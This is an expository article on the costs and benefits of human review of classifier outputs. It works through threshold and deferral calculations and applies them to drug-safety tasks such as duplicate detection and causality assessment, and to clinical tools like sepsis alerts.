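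Reviewing flags becomes less worthwhile as missed cases become more serious, because this review prevents 8,550 false alarms but adds 190 missed cases and requires 18,500 readings. Under the values used here, it is worthwhile only if a missed case is counted as equivalent to less than about 35 hours. Even if reading took no time, the limit would be 45 hours. A department worried mainly about missed cases therefore gains nothing from a second check on the flags unless it also changes the threshold or reads some of the unflagged cases.

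Delay can also cancel out the benefit of review. An unreviewed label takes effect immediately, while a flagged report may wait days for a specialist. At 20 hours per missed case, reading the flags saves 2,900 hours compared with no review, or about 18 minutes for each of the 9,500 serious reports that have to wait. If the company values the delay to a serious report at more than 18 minutes, the advantage disappears.

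Staffing also limits which arrangements are possible. If the 100,000 reports are a year's supply, reading the flagged reports takes 1,850 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. Reading every report takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs, so a company with only two specialists could not carry out the arrangements that require it.

### Moving the threshold

So far the model's threshold has stayed the same in every arrangement, which is often a mistake. Suppose the classifier's score is a reliable probability, so that about one in 20 reports scored at 5% is serious. Let M be the loss from a missed case, F the loss from a false alarm and c the time needed to read a report, all measured in hours. Without a reviewer, the company should label a report serious when its probability of being serious exceeds F/(F + M). *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop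 Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses this standard rule as its baseline. With M at 20 hours and F at one hour, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

If a person reads every flag, the best threshold becomes

[c + (1 − r)F] / [kM + (1 − r)F]

or about 0.8%. It is lower because the reviewer turns most false alarms from an hour's waste into six minutes of reading. If people read everything and either flag counts, the best threshold is vF/[vF + (1 − u)M], or 70% with independent errors. The reviewers will find most serious reports anyway, so the model should add a flag that nobody can overrule only when it is fairly sure.

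To see the effect on errors, assume that the scores of serious and non-serious reports follow two bell curves of equal width. The model's 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity then determine how far apart the curves are, and the best threshold in each arrangement gives these results:

| What people do | Best threshold | Missed | False alarms | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 413 | 10,500 | 18,800 |
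| Read only the flagged reports | 0.8% | 286 | 1,300 | 10,600 |
| Read everything, either flag counts, independent errors | 70% | 68 | 5,000 | 16,400 |

Adding a reviewer at the original threshold reduced the total burden from 19,000 to 16,100 hours. Lowering the threshold as well reduces it to 10,600 hours, although the reviewers then read about 36,000 reports instead of 18,500. If each missed case counts as 50 hours, the burden is about 18,200 hours when reviewers read the flagged reports at the best threshold for reviewed use, and 27,200 hours without review. Unreviewed use did better in the earlier comparison at 50 hours per missed case because the threshold had not been adjusted for the reviewer.

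Designers of alarms for cockpits, factories and power plants usually chose the setting that was best for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that this setting was not best for the alarm and operator together.

The direction of the change is less certain than it appears from the formulas. At the lower threshold, only 27% of the flagged reports are serious, down from 51%, and reviewers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the flags. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites Sorkin and Woods for the finding that an alarm may help an operator only if its false alarm rate is fairly low. In the example, the benefit of the lower threshold disappears if reviewers keep 95% of the correctly flagged reports instead of 98%. A department should therefore measure its reviewers' performance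 at the new threshold before relying on these savings.

There is also a limit to what a combination can achieve. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, measure how well a person or an alert separates true cases from others by the distance d′ between the two bell curves, in standard deviations. They estimate the best possible result of a person using a yes-or-no alert as

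√(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3d′ₕd′ₐ)

where d′ₕ is the person's value and d′ₐ the alert's. This assumes independent information and ideal use of the alert. The reviewers here have a d′ of 3.7 and the model 2.9, which together give at most 4.4. If each had equal sensitivity and specificity, that would be an improvement from about 97% for the reviewers alone to 98.5%. When one partner is much better, the other adds almost nothing and can easily do damage. A person with a d′ of 1 and an alert with a d′ of 2 reach only 2.06 at best, and less than the alert alone if the person trusts it too little.

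### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A company can also use two thresholds. The model labels reports that score above the higher threshold or below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. Computer scientists call methods that train a system to decide which cases to send to a person "learning to defer". *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2018 and 2020 that trained the model and the deferral rule together. In medicine, a 2023 system called CoDoC chose between an AI model's answer and the usual clinical process. *MPD²-Router* (2026) credits it with better accuracy and less work in screening.

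For a report with probability q of being serious, the expected costs are:

- qM for labelling it non-serious
- (1 − q)F for labelling it serious
- c + q(1 − k)M + (1 − q)(1 − r)F for sending it to a reviewer

The company picks the option with the lowest total in hours. If each missed case counts as 20 hours, a person should read the reports that the model estimates have a 0.8% to 63% chance of being serious. The model labels reports below that range non-serious and those above it serious. This misses about 145 serious reports and brings the total to 7,800 hours, less than any arrangement above. Most of the improvement comes from not sending reviewers obviously serious reports, 2% of which they would mistakenly label non-serious. Real reviewers probably make fewer mistakes on obvious cases, so the true saving would be smaller.

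*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) both assume that reviewers never err, as published versions of this rule often do. Under this assumption, the rule sends people every report between 0.5% and 90% in the example, including many that the model would handle more cheaply.

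*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for reviewer error. In its simpler model, where all errors cost the same, review is worthwhile if the chance that the automatic answer is wrong exceeds the sum of the reviewer's remaining error rate and the ratio of review cost to error cost. Using one confidence threshold for all tasks is therefore generally a poor choice.

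With two kinds of error, human review can be worthwhile only if c, the burden of reading and any delay, is less than (k + r − 1)FM/(F + M), which is about 53 minutes here. Otherwise, nothing should go to a person. If a reviewer guesses at random, k + r equals 1 and the limit is zero, so review is not worthwhile even when c is zero.

When there are more uncertain reports than the staff can read, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends starting with those where review saves the most, so each additional review saves less than the one before. Review saves the most when the two automatic labels have the same expected loss, not when the model is least sure. In the example, this happens when a report has a 4.8% probability of being serious, and reading it saves 47 minutes. Reading a report with a 50% probability saves only about 10 minutes, because the company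 would otherwise label it serious and risk no more than a one-hour false alarm.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a reviewer's opinion is worth exactly the expected gain from the actions it changes. They tested the idea with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists who looked for five conditions in 500 images. When false alarms and misses were counted as equally bad, a radiologist's opinion tended to improve the decision most in the cases where it most improved the prediction. When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a miss, the same opinions never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

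### When people make the combination worse

These formulas assume that reviewers have fixed error rates, but people also react to the model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had about 1,500 online participants judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than if they had followed it. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The best policy automated the confident cases and left the others to people. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people deciding every case with the AI's help. The results of a second experiment closely matched the predictions.

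In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Full automation would reach 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.0% if people decided every case with the model's help. The best division of cases between people and the model would still send 14% to people but reach only 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The participants were also amateurs, and the study counted both kinds of error equally, so the percentages do not transfer to safety specialists. They do show how a reviewer who improves results with one model can add errors with a better one.

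Wider evidence is consistent with this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that, on average, people working with AI perform better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. A company that only compares its reviewers with and without the model could therefore miss that the model would perform better without review.

A company that automates the clear cases still has to choose which error rate to limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses expert judgements on a sample of outputs to decide which ones a system can release without review, while keeping the error rate among released outputs below a chosen limit. Releasing answers just because an automated checker consistently scored them highly either exceeded the paper's 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

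For rare serious events, however, a 5% limit on errors in released outputs can be far too loose. In the example, only 0.6% of the unflagged reports are wrong, but those errors make up 5% of all serious reports. Under a 5% limit, the company could miss about 4,700 of its 10,000 serious reports. It should instead limit the share of serious reports missed.

That share is hard to estimate if people read only what the model sends them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system that uses its reviewers' answers to learn when to defer, taking into account both the cost of review and the delay to cases waiting in a queue. The answers arrive late, and only for the cases that the system deferred. A safety department that reads only flagged reports can likewise count every false alarm, but it has no direct count of the serious reports its model missed.

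## Choosing how much to automate in drug safety work

The seriousness classifier does only one of the jobs in a safety department, and the others may need more or less review. Different jobs produce different kinds of error. Staff might notice within a week that a program has mistaken two patients for one, but never find out that another program has misjudged whether a medicine caused a death.

CIOMS published detailed guidance on these choices in December 2025. Its working group began in early 2022 and consulted the public on a draft for nearly six weeks. The guidance offers seven principles, on risk, human oversight, validity, transparency, privacy, fairness and governance, and isn't binding. It prescribes no particular uses of AI, because the group expected such advice to go out of date quickly. An appendix describes eight uses of AI, most of them trials or research studies.

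### Justifying the absence of a person

CIOMS holds that, as a rule, some human oversight is always necessary. An organisation that leaves people out of a major or supporting process should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to limit the risk.

The rule applies when no human is "in/on-the-loop", which can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a department needs the risk assessment whenever nobody checks individual cases, while on a looser one, a weekly quality check counts as oversight and no assessment is needed. The strict reading is safer because rereading 50 reports a week doesn't protect the patients described in the other reports.

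CIOMS also cautions that human review does not by itself guarantee accurate output. Language models can produce invented answers that sound convincing, and people are more likely to overlook errors that are very rare, so a more accurate model can make its reviewer less effective. A risk assessment that relies on a specialist to check the output is incomplete unless it specifies which errors the specialist could catch.

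CIOMS suggests that experts should ideally leave to machines the work that machines can do well, and keep the work that experts do well and machines do poorly. A department therefore needs a way to tell these tasks apart. Wu and colleagues at the FDA propose asking whether a task is "computable". A task qualifies if people can define its inputs and outputs clearly, specify the processing precisely enough to trace each step, and judge the results by reliable, repeatable criteria. They treat computability as a matter of degree, and also consider how much error the task can tolerate, how much clinical judgement it needs and what a mistake would mean for the regulator.

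The last of the three conditions is the hardest to meet. The input and output of a causality assessment are easy to describe, but experts often disagree about which output is right.

Even for a computable task, the amount of review should depend on how serious a mistake would be and how likely someone is to notice it later.

| Task | What a mistake can cost | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|
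| Completeness check | A usable report lies among the rejects and misses its deadline | Someone rereads the rejects, or the reporter writes again |
| Duplicate detection | A missed duplicate inflates a count, and a false match removes a genuine case | A reviewer studies all the reports of one reaction together |
| Coding | Later searches miss the report | Someone compares the code with the reporter's own words |
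| Data extraction | A wrong date or dose misleads everyone who uses the record | A reviewer opens the original document |
| Seriousness triage | The regulator hears late, and a safety signal may be delayed | Someone rereads reports labelled non-serious |
| Signal detection | Patients keep taking a harmful medicine without a warning | More people are harmed, or a study finds the link |
| Causality assessment | The company misses a deadline or misjudges the medicine | Often it never does, because nobody can establish the right answer |

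### Completeness checks

The completeness check is the easiest of these tasks to automate. Wu and colleagues consider it well suited to fixed rules, so a department may not need a trained model. Free text is a little harder to check. If a pharmacist writes that "several customers" felt dizzy, the report mentions patients, but a person may have to decide whether it identifies one.

The main error to guard against is rejecting a usable report. If the program wrongly passes a report that names no medicine, whoever codes the medicine will notice. A department can reasonably skip reviewing the reports that pass and have a person read the ones the program rejects. This adds little work, since someone has to ask those reporters for the missing details anyway.

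### Duplicate detection

Some organisations have used AI to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s. Simple matching rules are still more common and easier to set up, but they perform worse. Duplicates are hard to find because they are extremely rare among all possible pairs of reports. In an example from CIOMS, a tenth of the reports in a database of one million have a single duplicate, and a random pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a duplicate. That means about 50,000 real pairs among 500 billion. A program that wrongly matched only one in a million of the other pairs would produce 500,000 false matches, ten for every real one.

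How readily the program should match reports depends on how its matches will be used. CIOMS suggests flagging more pairs if a person will check each one, and being more conservative if the software will remove duplicates automatically before a statistical search. Suppose a database contains 1,000 duplicate pairs. At a loose setting, the program finds 950 of them and makes 1,500 false matches. At a strict setting, it finds 700 and makes 10 false matches. Suppose also that a careful reviewer needs three minutes per pair and makes no mistakes.

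| Setting | Who removes the duplicates | Duplicates left in | Genuine reports removed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | A person, after checking each pair | 50 | 0 | About 120 hours |
| Wide | The software | 50 | 1,500 | None |
| Narrow | A person, after checking each pair | 300 | 0 | About 35 hours |
| Narrow | The software | 300 | 10 | None |

The wide setting works well only with a reviewer. At the narrow setting, the reviewer spends 35 hours recovering 10 reports and cannot address the 300 duplicates that the program never showed them.

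Losing ten reports can matter because false matches are most likely among reports that resemble each other, and reports of a new reaction often do. For example, three women of similar age might develop the same rare blood clot a week after the same vaccine. If the statistical search lists only combinations with at least three reports, merging two of their reports takes the vaccine and the clot off the list. A missed duplicate may instead put a harmless combination on the list, where a specialist can find the mistake.

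CIOMS's appendix describes a system at this scale. An unnamed regulator had more than 28 million reports and was receiving about 8,000 a day. With an academic partner, it built software that works in stages:

1. It discards pairs of reports that have too little in common, such as different patient details.
2. It compares the remaining pairs, using both the structured fields and the written accounts, and scores their similarity.
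3. It links pairs above a threshold into networks and splits these into tight groups of probable duplicates.
4. It picks the most representative report in each group and marks the others as duplicates.

In an early study, the matching method found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, and 95% of its matches were correct. Among reports on biologics, it found only 13% of known pairs, but all of its matches were correct. After refinement, it scored above 0.9 in some tests on the F-measure, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of matches that are correct) on a scale from 0 to 1. The finished software then outperformed the regulator's existing methods on a set of 2,300 reports in which medical reviewers had labelled the duplicates. By the end of July 2025, it had screened more than 30 million reports.

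Oversight has not kept up with automation. Reviewers who study a series of reports can check and correct the groups, but CIOMS acknowledges that people cannot confirm the output as a whole. The regulator intends to carry out periodic audits but has no solid quality assurance plan yet. CIOMS describes removing duplicates from statistical searches first as a step already in use and later as a plan. A false match does the most damage in this use, but CIOMS notes that nobody has studied how removing duplicates affects the discovery of safety signals.

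CIOMS concludes that human control "eliminates any risks" when reviewers study a series of reports. This is hard to reconcile with its caution about human review. A reviewer can correct a group of reports shown on the screen, but might not recognise a duplicate that the software left out of it.

It may also be too pessimistic about checking new reports. If one in 20 had a suspected duplicate, staff would have 400 pairs a day to check, or about 20 hours of work at three minutes each. A large regulator could staff that if it thought the errors mattered enough. Another arrangement would take less staff time: remove duplicates automatically at a narrow setting, keep the removed reports, and have a person check the matches for any combination of medicine and event close to the threshold for investigation. Wu and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 60% in manual work from such tools. They think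 reviewers have accepted the tools partly because the method resembles what a person would do.

### Coding and data extraction

Departments usually code events with MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share. Wu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 87% to 90% for ALIGN, a language model system that proposes several codes and then evaluates them. Its developers designed it for old clinical trial data, and it may do worse on letters from patients. Some of its apparent errors may be harmless. CIOMS points out that several terms can be acceptable for the same phrase, so a test that allows only one counts reasonable choices as mistakes.

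In coding, the pattern of errors matters more than the rate. If a program scatters 10% of fainting reports among related terms, a search for fainting still finds the other 90%. But if it always codes one common phrase for fainting as dizziness, and patients in one country use that phrase, the search could miss most of that country's cases. Listing the most frequent phrases and checking the code for each is a much quicker way to find such errors than reading random reports. If the program always gives the same phrase the same code, each check holds for every report with that phrase. CIOMS considers coding suitable for automation with minimal human intervention, which seems right with a check of this kind.

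Data extraction deserves more review, because a wrong date can make a reaction appear to precede the medicine that caused it. In a trial described in CIOMS's appendix, a drug company used GPT-4 to fill in case record fields from the source documents. Four experienced staff processed reports either by hand or with the fields already filled in. The model extracted an average of 69.4 pieces of information per report, of which 2.4 needed correction. Staff still checked everything, but saved about 20 minutes per report, or 39%.

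The company could save more time by dropping the check, but at 2.4 errors per report, 100,000 reports would contain about 240,000 wrong entries. Staff can also miss errors during the check, because attention tends to slip when they have to find two or three errors among nearly 70 entries. If the 2.4 corrections include only errors that staff noticed, the true number is higher. A department with limited time should concentrate on the entries that affect later decisions, such as dates, doses, outcomes and medicine names.

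Another company has used AI since 2021 to translate incoming reports into English. It reduced translation effort by about 30% for Portuguese, the first language. Human translators still check every text, although fewer than 10% now need correction. The team is considering checking only samples instead.

Wu and colleagues ran a small comparison in which models had to find safety-related concepts in written reports and mark exactly where each one began and ended. They trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on 80% of about 800 annotated FDA reports and tested it on the rest. Llama-4, a much larger general-purpose model, received instructions but no training for the task. BioBERT reached an F1 score (F-measure) of 0.54, against 0.42 for Llama-4. On vaccine reports, BioBERT scored 0.53 and Llama-4 scored 0.31.

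Neither model is accurate enough to use without human review. If precision and sensitivity were equal, a score of 0.54 would mean that the model missed 46% of the concepts and that 46% of what it marked was wrong. The comparison also favoured the small model, which had been trained on hundreds of examples. Llama-4 often invented the numbers that mark a phrase's position in the text. These errors make it harder to trace an entry back to its source, but they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the report. Llama-4 was also more than a year old when the paper appeared in August 2026. The paper uses the result to illustrate the value of training for a specific task, and the result shouldn't be read as a limit on what current models can extract.

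### Seriousness triage

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that searched hospital reports for allergic reactions. The model improved detection by 24% and reduced the need for manual review by 64%.

According to CIOMS, EMA's reflection paper allows a more flexible approach to AI in pharmacovigilance than in other areas, for example to improve severity scoring, as long as the company validates, monitors and documents the model's performance.

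Since the missed cases are among the reports labelled non-serious, a department should spend most of its review time on those reports. A specialist should read all of them for a medicine in its first years on the market, because a missed report may be one of the first signs of a new harm. For a medicine that people have taken for decades, a department could justify accepting most labels without review, except on reports involving deaths, pregnancies or children.

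### Signal detection and very rare harms

Signal detection has relied on unreviewed classification for longer than any other task here. Statistical programs list combinations of medicine and event, and nobody reviews the combinations they leave out. Newer programs at the World Health Organization's database and at the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, Lareb, choose the combinations with predictive models, which can factor in the quality of the reports and how many countries they come from, as well as the number of reports. Specialists still assess the combinations that the programs select.

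One study in CIOMS's appendix, on the migraine-prevention medicine galcanezumab, went further by automating part of the work of dismissing false alarms. The researchers' software chose comparison medicines and looked for events that were unusually common in reports on galcanezumab. A statistical method called a conditional inference tree then identified other medicines that the patients in these reports were often taking. If the official product information for one of those medicines already listed the event, the researchers removed the affected reports and repeated the calculation.

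In this way they could dismiss 20% of the apparent signals in the comparison with erenumab, a similar migraine medicine. The figures were 14% with topiramate and 13% with amitriptyline, two older medicines. For the signals that remained, the method cut the number of reports to examine by 15% to 26%. Experts validated the output by hand, and the product information check was still partly manual.

These figures measure the work saved but not how often the method would dismiss a real harm. Another medicine with the same side effect is a plausible alternative cause, but the two medicines may have caused the reaction together. Removing every such report could hide a dangerous interaction. Until somebody tests the method on harms that regulators later confirmed, a specialist should approve each dismissal.

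The most worrying error is what CIOMS calls a "black swan" event, the late detection of a grave and unexpected harm from a widely used medicine. Average performance is a poor guide to this risk, because a model learns from past reports and a new reaction may not resemble any of them. A classifier could have 95% sensitivity for serious reports overall and still miss every report of one unfamiliar reaction.

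Random checks offer little protection against missing a rare new reaction. Suppose a company leaves 81,500 reports a year unread, and five of them describe such a reaction. If a specialist reads 50 of the unread reports at random each week, the chance of seeing at least one of the five over the year is about 15%. The specialist would still have to recognise it as unusual.

Having people read every report would help, but only to a degree, because five specialists might each read one of the five reports and see nothing remarkable, whereas a statistical search could connect them. Human review and statistical search work best together. Every report should stay in the search, whatever label a model has given it, and people should also read the reports least like the model's training data, such as those on new medicines or on events missing from the product information. Having the model refer only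 low-confidence cases to people is a weaker safeguard, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unlike anything in its training data.

### Causality assessment

Assessors often use a standard method to judge whether a medicine caused an event. The Naranjo scale scores the answers to ten questions, such as whether the event followed the medicine and whether it had other possible causes. The total places the case in one of four categories, from "doubtful" to "definite". The World Health Organization's system has written criteria for categories such as "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely".

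CIOMS's appendix describes a drug company's Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a probability for each link. Its designers based the links on a decision tree they had developed with drug safety physicians. They trained the model on 50,000 cases that medical experts had already assessed, and tested it on another 20,000. It found 90% of the cases that the experts had judged to be related to the medicine. Of the cases it labelled as related, the experts had judged 78% the same way. A version that learned its own links from the data did worse.

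For every 1,000 related cases, the model would miss 100 and wrongly label about 260 unrelated cases as related. If the company used it without review, the false labels would mostly cause unnecessary reporting, while the 100 missed cases might never reach the regulator. One of the model's inputs was the original reporter's opinion on the cause, so part of its success may come from repeating a human judgement. The study covered only reports the company had solicited, which the paper describes as lower risk. The paper does not set out a quality system for routine use, and the final decision appears to stay with a specialist.

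The pharmacovigilance centre in Porto routinely uses a Bayesian network whose structure was defined by experts. Algarvio and colleagues report that it cut processing times from days to hours and agreed closely with expert judgement. They present it as support for the centre's decisions.

More recent studies use language models. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each on 55 FDA reports. The reports contained 337 pairs of a medicine and an event, and three experts had used the World Health Organization's system to rate how likely each medicine was to have caused the event. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, depending on the model and the instructions. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave this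 answer would have been more accurate than the worst combination of model and instructions.

The best combination, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.90 for "unlikely" and 0.79 for both "probable" and "certain", although only five pairs were "certain". Its score for "possible" was only 0.29. The researchers had chosen reports with complete treatment dates and rearranged them into a uniform format, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary reports. Ha and colleagues conclude that the models are unsuitable for independent decisions but could help with preliminary sorting.

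*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided causality assessment among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the product label, one looked for objective evidence and one reasoned about the case. The final categories matched the experts' for 79% of 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FDA reports. An earlier test of biomedical language models, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann and colleagues), reached 63%.

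A junior assessor read the agents' reasoning and assigned the scores, so the 79% is not a result for full automation. A junior assessor also drafted the reference answers, which a senior expert then reviewed. If the same junior assessor did both, some of the agreement may reflect that person's habits.

High agreement can also be misleading when most cases have the same answer. On the question about alternative causes, the scores matched in 85% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27. The system added little to the task of ruling out other causes, which is often the hardest part of the assessment.

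Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) report in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* that nobody had systematically reviewed this research by mid-2026. Their preliminary search found 196 articles worth reading in full, and they expected to submit their findings by the end of December.

### When experts disagree

In a pilot by Wu and colleagues, a language model mostly agreed with human reviewers on clear cases but was too confident about ambiguous ones. It tended to accept a case as suitable for a causality assessment when the reviewers had decided that they couldn't make a reliable judgement. The pilot covered only one series of reports, but the weak results for "possible" in Ha and colleagues' study are consistent with its findings.

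Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for this task, given the 61% rate of full agreement that Wu and colleagues cite. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that assessors make independent mistakes at the same rate. Then 61% agreement would mean that each assessor was right about 73% of the time if two people assessed each case, or about 85% if three did. A model that was always right would appear wrong in 15% to 27% of cases when compared with one of these experts, and a model that matched the expert perfectly would repeat the expert's mistakes.

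Agreement can improve if experts first settle how to apply the criteria. The experts in Ha and colleagues' study failed to reach the required level of agreement in their first practice round. After discussing their differences, they passed the second, and in the main study they reached a kappa of 0.76. The best model's kappa against the experts' majority was 0.64. The two kappas were calculated slightly differently, but they suggest the model was not far behind a typical expert. It was also more consistent, with a kappa of 0.92 between repeated runs, though a model can repeat the same mistake.

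A department testing a causality model should have several experts rate each case separately and keep all their answers. A single "correct" label would hide the cases on which experts disagree, and those are where overconfidence does harm. The department can count the model's errors in the usual way when the experts agree, and check whether the model's output also indicates uncertainty when they don't.

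When specialists often reach different conclusions from the same report, one specialist's approval of the model's rating can't guarantee that it is right, which also weakens one argument for human review. A second independent assessment might improve accuracy more than that approval, at least for cases that could change what a company tells patients.

### Which decisions must stay with people

Wu and colleagues conclude that final decisions must remain under human oversight. Their main reason is that a causality assessment has to support its answer with an argument that a human expert finds trustworthy, and they think that, for now, only people can judge whether it does. They accept that this may change as models improve.

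This argument is strong for decisions that other people need to examine and challenge. A regulator that withdraws a medicine, for example, has to explain its reasons to patients, doctors and the manufacturer. The argument is much weaker for the thousands of small judgements made beforehand, such as coding "blacked out" as fainting or treating two copies of the same letter as one report, because nobody needs a persuasive case for them.

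One reason to fully automate such steps is the volume of reports. The FDA received more than two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to Lopez and colleagues. Reviewing every code and every suspected duplicate takes specialists away from the assessments that need them. Software can also apply the same rule to every report, and the department can undo many of the software's mistakes if it keeps the original text. Wu and colleagues themselves favour automating routine, well-defined steps, so the disagreement is mainly about which steps fit that description.

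The phrase "final decision" does not mark that point clearly. Removing a report as a duplicate is final for that report if nobody looks at it again. A committee may later decide what to do about the medicine, but it can only weigh the evidence that reaches it. A department should therefore treat a step as final whenever it can remove a case from everyone's view, and either have a person check those removals or show in its risk assessment why that check is unnecessary.

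The evidence supports using models in causality assessment to gather the dates, test results and alternative explanations, and to sort the clearest cases. A specialist should still make the assessment when it could affect a reporting deadline or contribute to a possible signal, even if the model labels the case "unrelated".

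## Choosing how much to automate in patient care

When a model misses a case in a hospital, the patient may miss treatment that could have helped. Even so, some clinics let software give patients results that no specialist has checked, while hospitals with sepsis alerts leave every treatment decision to staff. The table lists four arrangements, from least to most autonomous.

| Arrangement | Question of interest | What the model settles by itself |
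|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Is this patient developing sepsis? | Whether staff see an alert |
| Mammogram triage | Does this woman need further tests for breast cancer? | Whether one or two radiologists read the images |
| Chest X-ray reporting | Does this X-ray show an abnormality? | That an X-ray is normal |
| Diabetic eye screening | Does this patient need to see an eye specialist? | Whether to refer the patient |

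### Sepsis alerts that staff may ignore

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Hundreds of American hospitals look for it with a model built into patient record software from Epic Systems. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff see an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. They can then examine the patient, order tests or do nothing.

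The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2018, performed badly in a study of 38,455 hospital stays. It identified 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive results were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. When each system's threshold was set so that the model identified 60% of cases before onset, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more alerts.

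The model can miss well over 40% of sepsis cases, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. Of 100 patients with sepsis there, about 30 would have no usable score and the model would flag 42 of the other 70, so 58 would get no warning in time.

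Staff also have to deal with false alarms. They would have to respond to or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such figures depend on how alerts are counted. At three Boston-area hospitals, the model produced 6 false alerts for each true one when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed its predictions hour by hour. The second figure is closer to what a nurse on a ward would experience. Many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

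Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation it greatly reduced the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that it can also hide alerts that matter. They scored how well the model ranked patients who would soon develop sepsis above those who would not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, so muting may do less harm elsewhere. A hospital can check by counting the true alerts that muting would remove.

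Showing that alerts save lives is harder. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarises the largest randomised evidence, the SCREEN trial by Arabi and colleagues. The trial tested a simple rule, not an AI model. An alert appeared if a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Five Saudi hospitals switched the alerts on in groups of wards, in random order, while they ran silently on the other wards. Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

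The benefit in SCREEN therefore depends on the adjustment, and the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients kept changing. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were more common with visible alerts. Many alerts also had little effect. Doctors acknowledged them for 72% of the patients who triggered one. But only 14% of these patients had a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% of patients with silent alerts.

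Results from routine use are mixed. In February 2026, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues reported on four English hospital groups in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after they introduced digital alerts, but the fall was statistically significant in only one after adjustment for earlier trends and the mix of patients. Staff found alerts more useful on general wards than in intensive care, and where an emergency team was available around the clock.

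A team of this kind may explain a more encouraging result at 11 US hospitals, where an Epic model that predicts general deterioration sent its most urgent alerts straight to rapid response teams. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%. But the study compared periods before and after the change, and the hospitals trained staff at the same time, so it cannot isolate the model's effect.

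In an older study of a sepsis alert called TREWS, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than the others. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, where patients would do better anyway.

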